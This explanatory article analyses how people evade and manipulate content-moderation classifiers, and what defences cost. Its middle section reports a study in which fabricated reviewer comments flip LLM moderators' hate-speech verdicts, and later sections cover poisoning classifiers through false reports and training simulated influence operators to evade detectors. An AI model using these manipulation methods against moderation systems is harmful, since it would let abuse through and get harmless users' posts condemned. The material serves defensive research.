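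When plain retraining fails to reach a stable point, there is probably no other efficient procedure that finds one in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a procedure could exist only if there were also an efficient way to find Nash equilibria, the points in a game where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The result holds once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, even when the loss is quadratic and the population's reaction is linear. It is about worst cases, so a particular platform's problem could still be manageable.

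Convergence can also disappoint. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) analyse a model that predicts a single number, where a change in the model shifts both the average of the data (by a factor $\mu$) and their spread (by a factor $\sigma$). Retraining settles on a model whose risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by a proportion of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\mu)^2}$$

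If both factors are 0.5, the proportion is 1, so the stable model has twice the necessary risk. They also show that retraining on equally large samples each time never quite converges, because every sample brings fresh random error. Penalising large departures from the previous model fixes this. A different penalty can fix the poor stable point, but setting it correctly requires $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which a platform would have to estimate. On a platform, slower updates also leave each successful disguise working for longer.

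### What a filter can achieve when people respond to it

So far the platform's aim has been accuracy. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, instead ask how a filter affects what people say. In their model, each user has a sincere message but gains attention by moving it towards a harmful trend. With $x$ as the sincere message, $z$ as the published one and $e$ as the direction of the trend, a user whose post stays up receives

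$$z^\top e - c\,\lVert z - x\rVert^2$$

Without a filter, a user's best choice is to post at $x + e/2c$. If the filter would block that post, a user whose sincere message is acceptable moves to the nearest point that passes. For example, if a user's sincere view sits at 0.2 on a scale of extremity and $e$ and $c$ are both 1, the user would post at 0.7 without a filter and at 0.5 with a filter set at 0.5. Ahmadi and colleagues measure "social distortion" by the squared distance from the sincere message, which here falls from 0.25 to 0.09. They prove that adding a filter never increases this distortion for any user.

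That result depends on whose distortion the model counts. Someone whose sincere view is 0.6 would have to post at 0.5 or have the post blocked, and the model counts neither outcome as distortion because it treats moving toward compliance with the guidelines as beneficial. This is reasonable for someone inciting violence but much less so for a dissident. The paper addresses lost speech separately by limiting the share of users whose preferred post the filter would block.

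Reducing distortion and preserving free speech then conflict. In a simple example with messages spread evenly over a disc, free speech improves steadily as the filter loosens, but distortion falls most at an intermediate strictness, because a very strict filter removes nearly everyone and a very lenient one restrains nobody. Ahmadi and colleagues advise placing the filter's boundary where many posts lie close to it, so that it restrains people without removing them. Finding the best such filter is NP-hard even when its boundary is a straight line.

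When users exaggerate for attention, a filter can make their posts milder, but an evader's post may only look milder. Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, cover that case with a model in which a sender writes a message, a moderator may block, flag or alter it, and a receiver decides what to do. They call moderation robust if the receiver can't bring about the original outcome by reading the moderated messages differently. Moderation can be robust only if it removes information, so that nobody can reconstruct the original message from what gets through.

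Once senders can adapt as well, the moderator has to remove the information in every form they might use. Kominers and Shapiro give the example of a filter that erases correct instructions for making a weapon. The filter fails if a sender lists the steps in reverse and the receiver knows to reorder them, or if the receiver can find the same instructions on another platform. By this standard, retraining a classifier to catch one disguise is not enough if another disguise can carry the same message.

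Removing information to prevent harm also prevents people from using it well. If the same instructions can be used to make a weapon or a useful fertiliser, a filter that removes them prevents both. The paper proves that, in general, a moderator can rule out the worst outcomes and keep all the better ones only if the better ones don't depend on the removed information.

False claims are a harder case. Someone who would call a vaccine dangerous whatever the evidence showed conveys nothing about its safety, so there is no information to remove. Blocking the claim can't stop a person from refusing the vaccine, and a reader who thinks the fact-checkers are biased can ignore a warning label. Kominers and Shapiro suggest that this is one reason platforms adopted fact-checking later than most other policies, and that X and Meta have cut it back, though they also mention its expense.

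A policy that readers could undo is not robust by this definition, but it can still be useful because many readers won't undo it. The paper cites survey experiments in which people believed statements less when they were marked as false, including one that found the same among people with little trust in fact-checkers. For insults, the aim may simply be to keep certain words off the site, which a moderator can do without removing information. But changing the words doesn't prevent the harm if the target still understands the insult.

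### How missed posts become harmless examples

In the usual theory of strategic classification, a harmful post that its author has reworded to avoid detection is still labeled harmful in the next training set. On a real platform, someone has to notice the post before it can get that label.

Take 1,000 posts that contain a new code word, of which 600 are harmful. The classifier catches 30 of these and users report another 20. If the platform treats everything else as harmless, its training data show 50 harmful posts and 950 harmless ones. With $h$ as the true share of harmful posts and $r$ as the share of them that the platform finds, the apparent share is

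$$h \times r = 0.60 \times \tfrac{50}{600} = 0.05$$

If half the posts in the training set are labeled "harmful", but only 5% of the posts containing a particular word are, that word looks like evidence that a post is harmless. The next classifier gives posts with the word lower scores and catches fewer of the harmful ones, which makes the word look even safer.

This loop can settle into a state where retraining no longer corrects the classifier's mistakes. Once the classifier passes every post with the code word and the platform labels them all harmless, its predictions match the labels it is retrained on. The recorded error on these posts is then zero, even though the classifier catches none of the harmful ones, which means its true recall on them is zero.

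A similar gap opens when only reviewed posts have labels. Suppose reviewers see posts scoring between 0.70 and 0.95, and software removes anything higher. A harmful post disguised well enough to score 0.10 never reaches a reviewer. Above 0.95, if the platform records every automatic removal as a harmful example, the classifier learns from its own decisions. If it wrongly removes a harmless post, the next version learns to make the same mistake, unless the author appeals and the platform corrects the label.

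Reviewing a random sample of all posts would break both loops, but slowly. If a disguise appears in one post in 10,000 and reviewers check 5,000 random posts a day, they will see it once every two days on average. Collecting 200 examples would take more than a year, even if they recognised every one. User reports and investigators who search for related posts can supply examples much sooner.

Attackers can also use reports to poison a classifier, which means corrupting the examples, labels or reports it learns from. Suppose a group reports 2,000 harmless posts by members of a community it dislikes. If reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of the reports, the platform records 100 harmless posts as harmful. The damage depends on what happens to the other 1,900. If they enter the training data labelled "harmless", they outnumber the mistakes 19 to one. If the platform keeps only the removed posts for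 training and draws its harmless examples from elsewhere, the community's ordinary vocabulary appears mainly in examples labelled harmful. A system that removed posts automatically after enough reports would be worse, because all 2,000 could be labelled harmful.

### Fabricated reviewer comments

An LLM moderator that follows a written policy doesn't need labelled examples in the same way, so it avoids some of these problems. But platforms may let reviewers comment on its decisions, and false comments can corrupt those decisions directly. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested this. A model classified a post as hateful or not. It was then given its own verdict and a comment supposedly written by a trained human annotator who disagreed, and it classified the post again.

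Some comments only stated the opposite label. Others added a reason that fitted the particular post, a changed rule for what counts as hateful, or both. Lu and colleagues use "whitewashing" for making hateful posts pass and "smearing" for getting harmless posts condemned. The false rule for whitewashing excluded anything indirect or open to another reading from what counts as hateful, while the one for smearing included anything that might reinforce a prejudice.

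The table shows each model's accuracy on one of their two datasets, before the comments were added and with the type of comment that lowered its overall accuracy most.

| Model | All posts | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% → 63% | 78% → 56% | 90% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% → 44% | 89% → 54% | 80% → 34% |
| Claude 4.5 | 86% → 38% | 83% → 34% | 89% → 41% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78% → 45% | 65% → 60% | 91% → 30% |
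| Qwen3-8B | 76% → 22% | 85% → 38% | 67% → 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 4% | 75% → 1% | 71% → 8% |

The three large models were almost equally accurate at first, but their accuracy differed widely after pushback. Simply being told that the annotator disagreed lowered Claude 4.5's accuracy to 42%, while GPT-5.1's stayed at 81%. Most of the models were easier to persuade to flag harmless posts than to stop flagging hateful ones, but Llama tended to show the opposite pattern. Newer models have since replaced the three large models and may respond differently.

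A model whose decisions never changed in response to comments would resist the attack, but honest corrections couldn't improve it either. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same kind of comment in support of the correct label, its accuracy rose from 76% to 97%, whereas false comments lowered it to 22%. If a share $p$ of comments are false and the rest are correct, accuracy is roughly $97 - 75p$ per cent, which is above the original 76% if fewer than about 28% of comments are false. Comments from a mostly honest review team would help this model on average, but an attacker who chose a few targets could still reverse the decisions that mattered to them.

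Defensive instructions helped only partly. Telling Qwen3-8B to ignore the annotator's opinion and judge the text afresh brought its accuracy back up to 44%, but the same instruction raised Gemma's by only about two points. Showing Qwen3-8B a correct comment before the false one raised its accuracy to 54%, mostly because it then called nearly everything hateful. It classified almost all the hateful posts correctly but only 8% of the harmless ones. A neutral request to reconsider lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy further.

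An attacker needs access to the reviewers' comments, perhaps as a dishonest or careless contractor. Many more people could attempt the attack if a platform showed its model the arguments that users make in reports and appeals. The study didn't test such arguments, which would carry less authority than a trained annotator's verdict. If a platform then trained its next model on the revised decisions, one false comment could affect many later posts.

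### Training against simulated operators

A platform can simulate how evaders will adapt instead of waiting for them to do it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) do this for covert state-run influence campaigns in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*. They used 20 campaigns that Twitter had exposed between 2018 and 2021, training on 12 and testing on the other eight.

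Their simulated operators choose the emotion of each post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait before the next one. A separate language model writes the text. The detector reads an account's posts in order and, after each one, decides whether to flag the account, pass it or wait for more posts. The operators and the detector train in turns. Some operators start by imitating the archived campaigns, some have already learned to attract attention, and some have practised evading another detector. The operators aim to evade detection, attract attention or both.

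Each side also trains against stored earlier versions of the other. Otherwise the detector would lose its ability to catch tactics that operators had stopped using. Finally, Tian and Rizoiu trained one detector against all the operators, from the easiest to catch to the hardest. It missed 15% of adaptive operators, compared with 43% for a detector trained only on the archived campaigns. Both detectors wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of genuine accounts.

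A detector might do well in that test only because it has seen those operators before. For the re-attack test, Tian and Rizoiu froze each detector and trained new operators to evade it, with the same training budget every time. The table gives each detector's worst result across the operators' three starting points, and the share it missed before the new training.

| How the detector was trained | Missed before re-attack | Missed after re-attack |
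|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 46% | 81% |
| Against one kind of adaptive operator | 33% | 64% |
| Against all kinds, in random order | 22% | 37% |
| Against all kinds, easiest first | 15% | 23% |

The second row shows the risk of narrow training. Variety among the opponents mattered more than the fact that they adapted. The operators this detector faced in training had practised evasion, and it missed only 31% of new operators with the same background, but 64% of those that started by imitating the archived campaigns.

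Operators that sought only attention generally became easier to catch, because they learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, as many of the archived campaigns had when Twitter caught them. An operator that wants both reach and secrecy has to trade some of one for the other.

The improvement carried over to real data. On campaigns by states absent from the training set, the full detector had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a detector trained on the archives alone. The best earlier system, which also uses connections between accounts, scored 0.79, so the gain over existing methods was small on this test.

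A false alarm rate of 10% is far too high for automatic removal. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an operator, the detector would flag nearly 120 genuine accounts for each operator it caught. Tian and Rizoiu compared operators with genuine users who posted about the same topics at a similar rate, so the false alarm rate for ordinary users might be lower. But the re-attack stopped after a fixed amount of training, and a patient operator could continue.

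Removing the text from the detector's input changed its main results by no more than two percentage points. The detector relies almost entirely on how accounts behave, so rewording posts would do little to evade it. The study therefore can't show whether this kind of training would protect a classifier whose only input is the text of a single post.

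## Defences and what each one costs

A platform's quickest response to evasion is to lower the threshold, which takes minutes and needs no new training data. In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 990,000 harmless posts, or 9,900. If a lower threshold raises the false positive rate to 3%, that number rises to 29,700.

Suppose the same change raises recall on rewritten posts from 19% to 40%. The platform then catches 2,100 more harmful posts but wrongly flags 19,800 more harmless ones, over nine for each extra harmful post caught. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a post would need 165 hours to check those 19,800. If nobody checks them, the mistakes stand and harm the people who wrote the posts.

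Let $v$ be the harm done by a missed post, $w$ the harm done by a wrongful removal, $\Delta R$ the gain in recall and $\Delta f$ the rise in the false positive rate. With $\pi$ as the share of posts that are harmful, a lower threshold is worthwhile only if

$$\pi\,\Delta R\,v > (1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,w$$

Here that means a missed post has to do at least 9.4 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. That is plausible for a credible threat but not for a mild insult. Evaders can also disguise their posts more heavily, and some abuse, such as implied hate on AutoMod, scores so low that a stricter setting catches little of it.

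Meta tuned its filters in 2025 to make fewer wrongful removals. According to TechRound, violent and graphic material rose to roughly 0.09% of viewed content on Facebook in the first quarter of that year, and Meta attributed part of the rise to this change.

### Who is wrongly flagged

False positives affect some groups of users more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. People who use reclaimed slurs run a similar risk, because language models' labels for which uses are hateful often differ from the judgments of the communities those slurs target.

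Penalties for repeat offences magnify differences in error rates between users. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who has five posts removed in a month, and two harmless users each post 100 times that month. The classifier wrongly removes 1% of one user's posts and 3% of the other's. If its mistakes are independent, the first user has about a 0.3% chance of suspension and the second about an 18% chance, so a threefold difference in the error rate produces a roughly fiftyfold difference in the risk of suspension.

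ECNL (2025), a European civil-liberties organisation, says platforms have disproportionately labelled Palestine-related posts as terrorist content. It warns that if many platforms build on the same language model, they will all inherit its bias unless they correct it. EFF, an American digital-rights group, cites a similar concern from the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD. GLAAD warns that systems without nuance or human oversight can suppress legitimate LGBTQ posts while failing to curb harassment.

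### Undoing changes to spelling

Normalisation software is meant to undo disguised text before the classifier receives the post. It replaces lookalike characters with ordinary letters, deletes invisible ones and closes up gaps inside words. This takes little computation, but fixed rules can damage honest text. For example, a rule that replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin ones they resemble, to catch disguised English posts, also corrupts Russian posts. A spelling corrector can turn a surname or a dialect word into an insult.

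A character-aware model learns which spellings belong together, so it doesn't need rules for matching them. Google (2023) describes one called RETVec, which it uses in Gmail's spam filter. RETVec replaces the tokeniser. It encodes each word's characters compactly, and a small network of about 200,000 parameters turns that code into the list of numbers the classifier uses. Its training uses altered text and a method that places similar items close together, so "gardne" should end up near "garden".

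When Google switched Gmail's filter to RETVec, the spam detection rate rose by 38%, the false positive rate fell by 19.4% and use of Google's specialised AI chips fell by 83%. Google doesn't give the starting figures. If 38% is a relative increase in recall, the old recall was at most about 72%, so the figure may describe one part of the filter or a difficult set of emails. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from a working product facing real spammers.

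Spammers can respond with correctly spelled words. Better handling of spelling doesn't by itself stop keyword stuffing, the addition of harmless words, which Google mentions as one of spammers' methods. It doesn't help with paraphrases or private jokes either. Google has also published RETVec's code, so an attacker can practise on that component, though not on Gmail's full filter.

### Training on altered posts

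Adversarial training shows a classifier altered texts with their correct labels. Engineers can add finished adversarial examples to the training set, which is called data augmentation. They can also alter the numbers inside the model. The fast gradient method, or FGM, calculates the direction $g$ in which a small change to a text's word representations would raise the error fastest, and moves them a distance $\varepsilon$ that way:

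$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The model then has to learn to classify the shifted version correctly.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared both methods with a repair that needs no retraining. A BERT classifier has 144 attention heads, which determine how much the model's representation of each word draws on the other words. The researchers switched off each head in turn and measured the error on texts that had fooled the classifier. If the error fell, the head had contributed to the misclassification. In a RoBERTa classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, switching off one head raised accuracy on these texts from 0.2% to 70.6%.

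The table compares the methods, with two heads switched off. Each cell gives accuracy on altered texts, then accuracy on unaltered ones. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Classifier and data | No defence | Heads off | FGM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | 0% / 95% | 66% / 95% | 43% / 95% | 66% / 89% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 0% / 94% | 73% / 94% | 69% / 95% | 59% / 84% |
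| BERT, ToxiGen | 0% / 82% | 29% / 81% | 35% / 83% | 45% / 83% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0% / 86% | 30% / 86% | 39% / 87% | 59% / 86% |

The results on Wikipedia comments provide little evidence about evasion, even though they make switching off heads look like the best choice. The attack on RoBERTa succeeded on 2,415 comments, but the test set contained only 583 toxic ones, so at least 1,832 of the successes (76%) were harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. The head that was switched off mainly detects toxicity. Without it, the classifier flags fewer comments of any kind, which automatically corrects many of those mistakes.

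The cost shows up when more of the posts are toxic. With two heads off, RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered comments fell by 1.67 points when 10% were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were. If $r$ is the loss in accuracy on toxic comments, which is the loss in recall, and $s$ is the loss on harmless ones, then

$$0.1r + 0.9s = 1.67 \qquad 0.9r + 0.1s = 36.88$$

This defence lowers recall by about 41 points and improves results on harmless comments by about 3 points. A platform that adopted it would let through a lot of undisguised abuse.

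Augmentation has a different drawback. On Wikipedia comments, it left RoBERTa with an error rate of 16.4% on unaltered text. Only 7.9% of that text was toxic, so even if the classifier missed every toxic comment, it also flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen, augmentation did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. RoBERTa's 59% accuracy on altered text there is the most relevant figure in the table for evasion, because nearly half of the altered texts were toxic. FGM was unstable on Wikipedia comments. BERT's accuracy on altered text dropped from 43% to 11% after one more pass through the training data, so an engineer has to know when to stop training.

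All these figures come from texts made to fool the undefended classifier. A user who adapts would attack the defended one, and old attacks predict poorly how well that would work. Texts that fooled BERT or RoBERTa fooled Llama Guard 2, a larger moderation model, at most 15% of the time overall, but an attack aimed directly at it succeeded 80.5% of the time. BeamAttack revealed the same problem in the hardened RoBERTa from the InCrediblAE competition.

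Switching off heads also protected some groups better than others. On altered ToxiGen statements, it raised BERT's accuracy by 40.6 points when the subject was Native Americans, but by only 9.8 points, the smallest gain, when the subject was Chinese people. The number of texts per group was small, but a platform that checked only the average would miss such a gap.

### Teaching the difference with near-identical pairs

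An adversarial example changes a text's wording but keeps its correct label, while a counterfactual example changes just enough of the text to change the correct label too. For example, the advertisement for the Golden Acorn savings club promises to double people's money in a week. If someone replaces only that promise with an offer of budgeting advice, the advertisement becomes acceptable. A classifier trained on both versions can't separate them by the club's name or the cheerful tone, so it has to use the promise.

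The Microsoft study *Disarming Strategic Text* produces such pairs automatically. Several language models mark the words that violate the policy, and the system uses the passages they agree on. A model then rewrites those passages to comply. The system classifies the rewritten text and keeps it only if the label has changed.

On real advertisements and toxic comments, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 6.3 points. That measure summarises how precise a classifier is at every level of recall, so it doesn't depend on one threshold. The best proportion of added examples differed between tasks, and the gains shrank beyond it, so each platform would have to find its own. It would also have to pay to run several language models on its training posts.

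The method addresses the weakness that lets an author hide a violation among harmless words. It gives less protection against an author who rewrites the violation itself in terms that weren't in the classifier's training data. It could also strengthen a bias that the models share. If they all misclassify a reclaimed word as an insult, they'll agree on the wrong passage, and their agreement will reinforce the same mistake in the classifier.

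### Simplifying claims before checking them

CAMOUFLAGE fools fact-checking systems with longer, more hedged versions of false claims. As a defence, Bethany and colleagues tried having GPT-4o simplify each claim before the detector received it. They told the model to keep the exact meaning, use direct language and remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers.

| System | Attack success rate | With simplification | Relative reduction |
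|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30% | 11% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40% | 21% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97% | 58% | 40% |

The researchers applied simplification to attacks that had already succeeded without it. In practice, an attacker would submit claims to the whole system, including the simplifier, and use the verdicts to look for wording that still gets past the classifier. With ten queries, the attacker would probably regain some of the success rate lost to simplification, although nobody has measured how much.

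Removing qualifiers can also change what an honest writer said. "Residents reportedly saw the bridge collapse" may be an accurate account of a rumour even if the bridge never collapsed. A system that simplified it to "The bridge collapsed" would penalise a careful reporter. The test included only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often simplification would cause a wrong verdict on an ordinary claim.

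### What a guarantee covers

The defences described so far have been shown to work only in tests, and a new attack can still defeat them. Certified robustness instead provides a proof that no change of a specified kind can alter the classifier's decision.

For a classifier that adds up word weights, the proof is short. Let $S(x_i)$ contain the $i$-th word of a post and its permitted replacements. The lowest total that any combination of replacements can reach is

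$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min_{u \in S(x_i)} w_u$$

If the lowest score that any combination of word substitutions can give a post is still high enough for the platform to flag it, no combination gets through. A 20-word post with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions, but finding that score requires checking only 100 weights.

Neural networks need a more elaborate method, such as interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value each number inside the network could take, layer by layer, up to the final score. The ranges tend to widen along the way, so the method may fail to certify a post that is in fact safe from the attack. Engineers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, as Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues did in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). Their model was 75% accurate on film reviews after the worst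 permitted substitutions, compared with 8% for an ordinary model and 35% for one trained with data augmentation.

The guarantee covers only swaps between synonyms on the list. An evader can still respell a word, add a sentence, change the layout or use a synonym that the designers left out. A certified decision can also be wrong. If the classifier flags a harmless post and the method certifies that decision, the post will stay blocked whichever listed synonyms its author tries.

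### Limiting what authors can learn

Platforms can also make the classifier harder for attackers to study without changing it. Limiting queries works well against the older word-replacement attacks, but the limit would have to be below ten queries to stop CAMOUFLAGE.

An evader can get round a limit on attempts by using more accounts, so the limit makes an attack more expensive. If an account costs $c$ and allows $m$ attempts before the platform suspends it, an attack that needs $n$ attempts costs about $cn/m$. For example, if an account costs one dollar and allows five attempts (both invented figures), 50 attempts cost ten dollars and ten attempts cost two. A professional scammer would pay that, but someone with a grudge and a single account might not. The honest users most likely to hit the limit are those whose posts the classifier most often misjudges.

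Platforms can also defend themselves by hiding or delaying their decisions. In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Stein, Chen and Mangla described the software that then checked every action on Facebook, about 25 billion a day. They treated abuse as a cycle in which attackers strike, the company detects the attack and builds a defence, and the attackers notice and change their method. Facebook wanted to detect attacks faster and keep attackers from noticing the defence for as long as possible, which it could do by obscuring its response.

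A platform that delays telling users it has flagged their posts still has to protect everyone else immediately. If it leaves a ticket scam online for a day to confuse the scammer, buyers lose money in the meantime. It can avoid this by hiding the post from everyone except its author, as Weibo sometimes did. A determined evader will check whether the post is visible from a second account, while an honest user may keep posting for weeks without realising that nobody else can see the posts.

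### Signals that are harder to fake

A user can reword a post in seconds, but an account's age, connections and past behaviour take longer to build up. Detectors that use these signals can catch a message however it is worded. The detector that Tian and Rizoiu trained against simulated operators hardly used the text at all. Evidence from how a post spreads also survives rewording, but it arrives too late for early detection.

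When platforms judge accounts by their history and activity, evaders respond by obtaining accounts that already have a good history. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. The owner of a stolen account can then be punished for what the thief does with it. After hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. This defence also harms new users, whose accounts have as little history as newly made fake ones, and activists who post the same message at the same time.

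In *FakeSpotter*, Spitale and Germani (2026) look for features of the text that are hard to change. They bet that a false story is less likely to go viral without certain persuasive features, such as an emotional appeal, a sinister opponent or a turning point. If they are right, removing these features to evade the detector would also reduce the story's reach.

FakeSpotter uses GPT-4o mini to score a text on 19 features, such as whether it confuses correlation with causation, contradicts itself or cites evidence. A simple statistical model, with separate versions for texts above and below 80 words, combines the scores into a risk estimate from 0 to 100. In a test on about 150 texts, it classified 79% correctly. It wrongly flagged 21% of short true texts and 23% of long ones. On a platform with 990,000 true posts, a 21% rate would mean 207,900 wrongful flags. Spitale and Germani advise against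 using the tool for consequential decisions without human oversight.

The experiment doesn't test the bet, because its texts were labelled as true or false, not by how widely people shared them, and nobody tried to rewrite them to evade the tool. One result also counts against the bet. Among short texts, supporting a claim with references was the strongest sign of truth, and an author can add references to a false post without making it less exciting. True posts can have the suspicious features too, as when a charity describes a famine or a campaigner accuses a company of hiding something, so the tool could wrongly flag people who write passionately about real wrongs.

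### Human review and the mistaken bans at Meta

Human reviewers can recognise some disguises that software misses and weigh context that a policy's writers didn't foresee, but they cost more and work more slowly. According to EFF, the work is often poorly paid and devastating to reviewers' mental health. ECNL doubts that language models will improve reviewers' conditions, because it thinks the platforms' real aim is to replace them and cut costs. CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, is more hopeful in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. It says that models may free human teams for harder cases and give users better explanations, but warns that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless.

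Human review also lets people correct the machine's mistakes, but in 2026 some Meta users could not find a way to do so. Constantin cites a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband on Facebook and Instagram accounts that had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and ruled out any further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person consider appeals.

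Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised, and repeated Meta's figure that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes. If the older tools were responsible, the five cases are not evidence against the new language models, but they do show the harm a wrongful decision can do when the appeal also fails.

The second set of complaints is about the newer systems. On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees, which Harrison Dupré summarises. The employees said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. They also said that some review teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta rejected the claim that its moderation was failing, repeated its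 test results and said that people could still appeal.

Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while some users fare worse. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate on all posts, and the models make 20% fewer mistakes than people on 90% of posts but 50% more on the other 10%. Overall, the models would make 13% fewer mistakes. If that 10% were posts in smaller languages, their speakers would be right to complain. Meta could settle the question by publishing error rates for each language and how it measured them.

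Relying less on human decisions may also make later models worse. According to heise online, Meta's moderation models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If software decides more of the appeals, the next model will have fewer independent corrections to learn from. Aswad and colleagues ask companies to audit their models' actual performance regularly and to use people's judgements in retraining. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) argue that companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they are confident enough that the process is accurate, and should give users an accessible way to get help.

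### Secret rules and the right to an explanation

Evaders can also use any detail that a platform publishes. Spitale and Germani withhold FakeSpotter's prompts, weights and thresholds because someone could use them to adjust a misleading story until it passed. They offer researchers restricted access instead. The case for withholding is strongest for details like these, because a person with the full scoring system could test a thousand versions of a story without querying the platform.

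Secrecy also makes bad moderation harder to challenge. A user who doesn't know which rule a post supposedly broke can't explain why the decision was wrong, and a group that the classifier misjudges can't show that it is misjudged more often than others. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says that platforms have often withheld details of their automation or made misleading statements about it. As a result, lawmakers and campaigners have sometimes demanded more or less automation without understanding what they were asking for.

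The EU's Digital Services Act largely favours explanation. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to name the rule, set out the facts behind the decision, say whether software was involved and explain how to challenge it. Because the duty covers demotion, a platform generally can't hide an EU user's post without telling them.

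The Act exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from its requirement to explain moderation decisions. This is sensible because spammers are best able to use large numbers of explanations to learn how to evade the classifier. But the platform decides who is a spammer, so an honest business that the classifier mistakes for one may get no explanation.

Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to have qualified staff supervise the handling of complaints, rather than leave it to software alone. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so if software alone rejected their appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, the decision would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Iramina, Spencer-Smith and Yan recommend similar protections in a policy brief, including quick restoration of posts removed by mistake and a right to demand human review of automated decisions.

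How much an explanation helps an evader depends on what it contains. "This post broke the rule on financial fraud" tells a scammer little beyond what the removal revealed, but it tells an honest trader what to dispute. A score, or a list of the phrases that raised it, would help the scammer much more. Jian and colleagues didn't test how much the reasons given to the *EvoHarmBench* attack program helped it. A platform can tell the user the rule and the facts, keep the score private, and let auditors examine the thresholds and the error rates for different groups. Some users would still be unable to find out why the classifier misread their words, and would have to rely on the auditors to notice the error.
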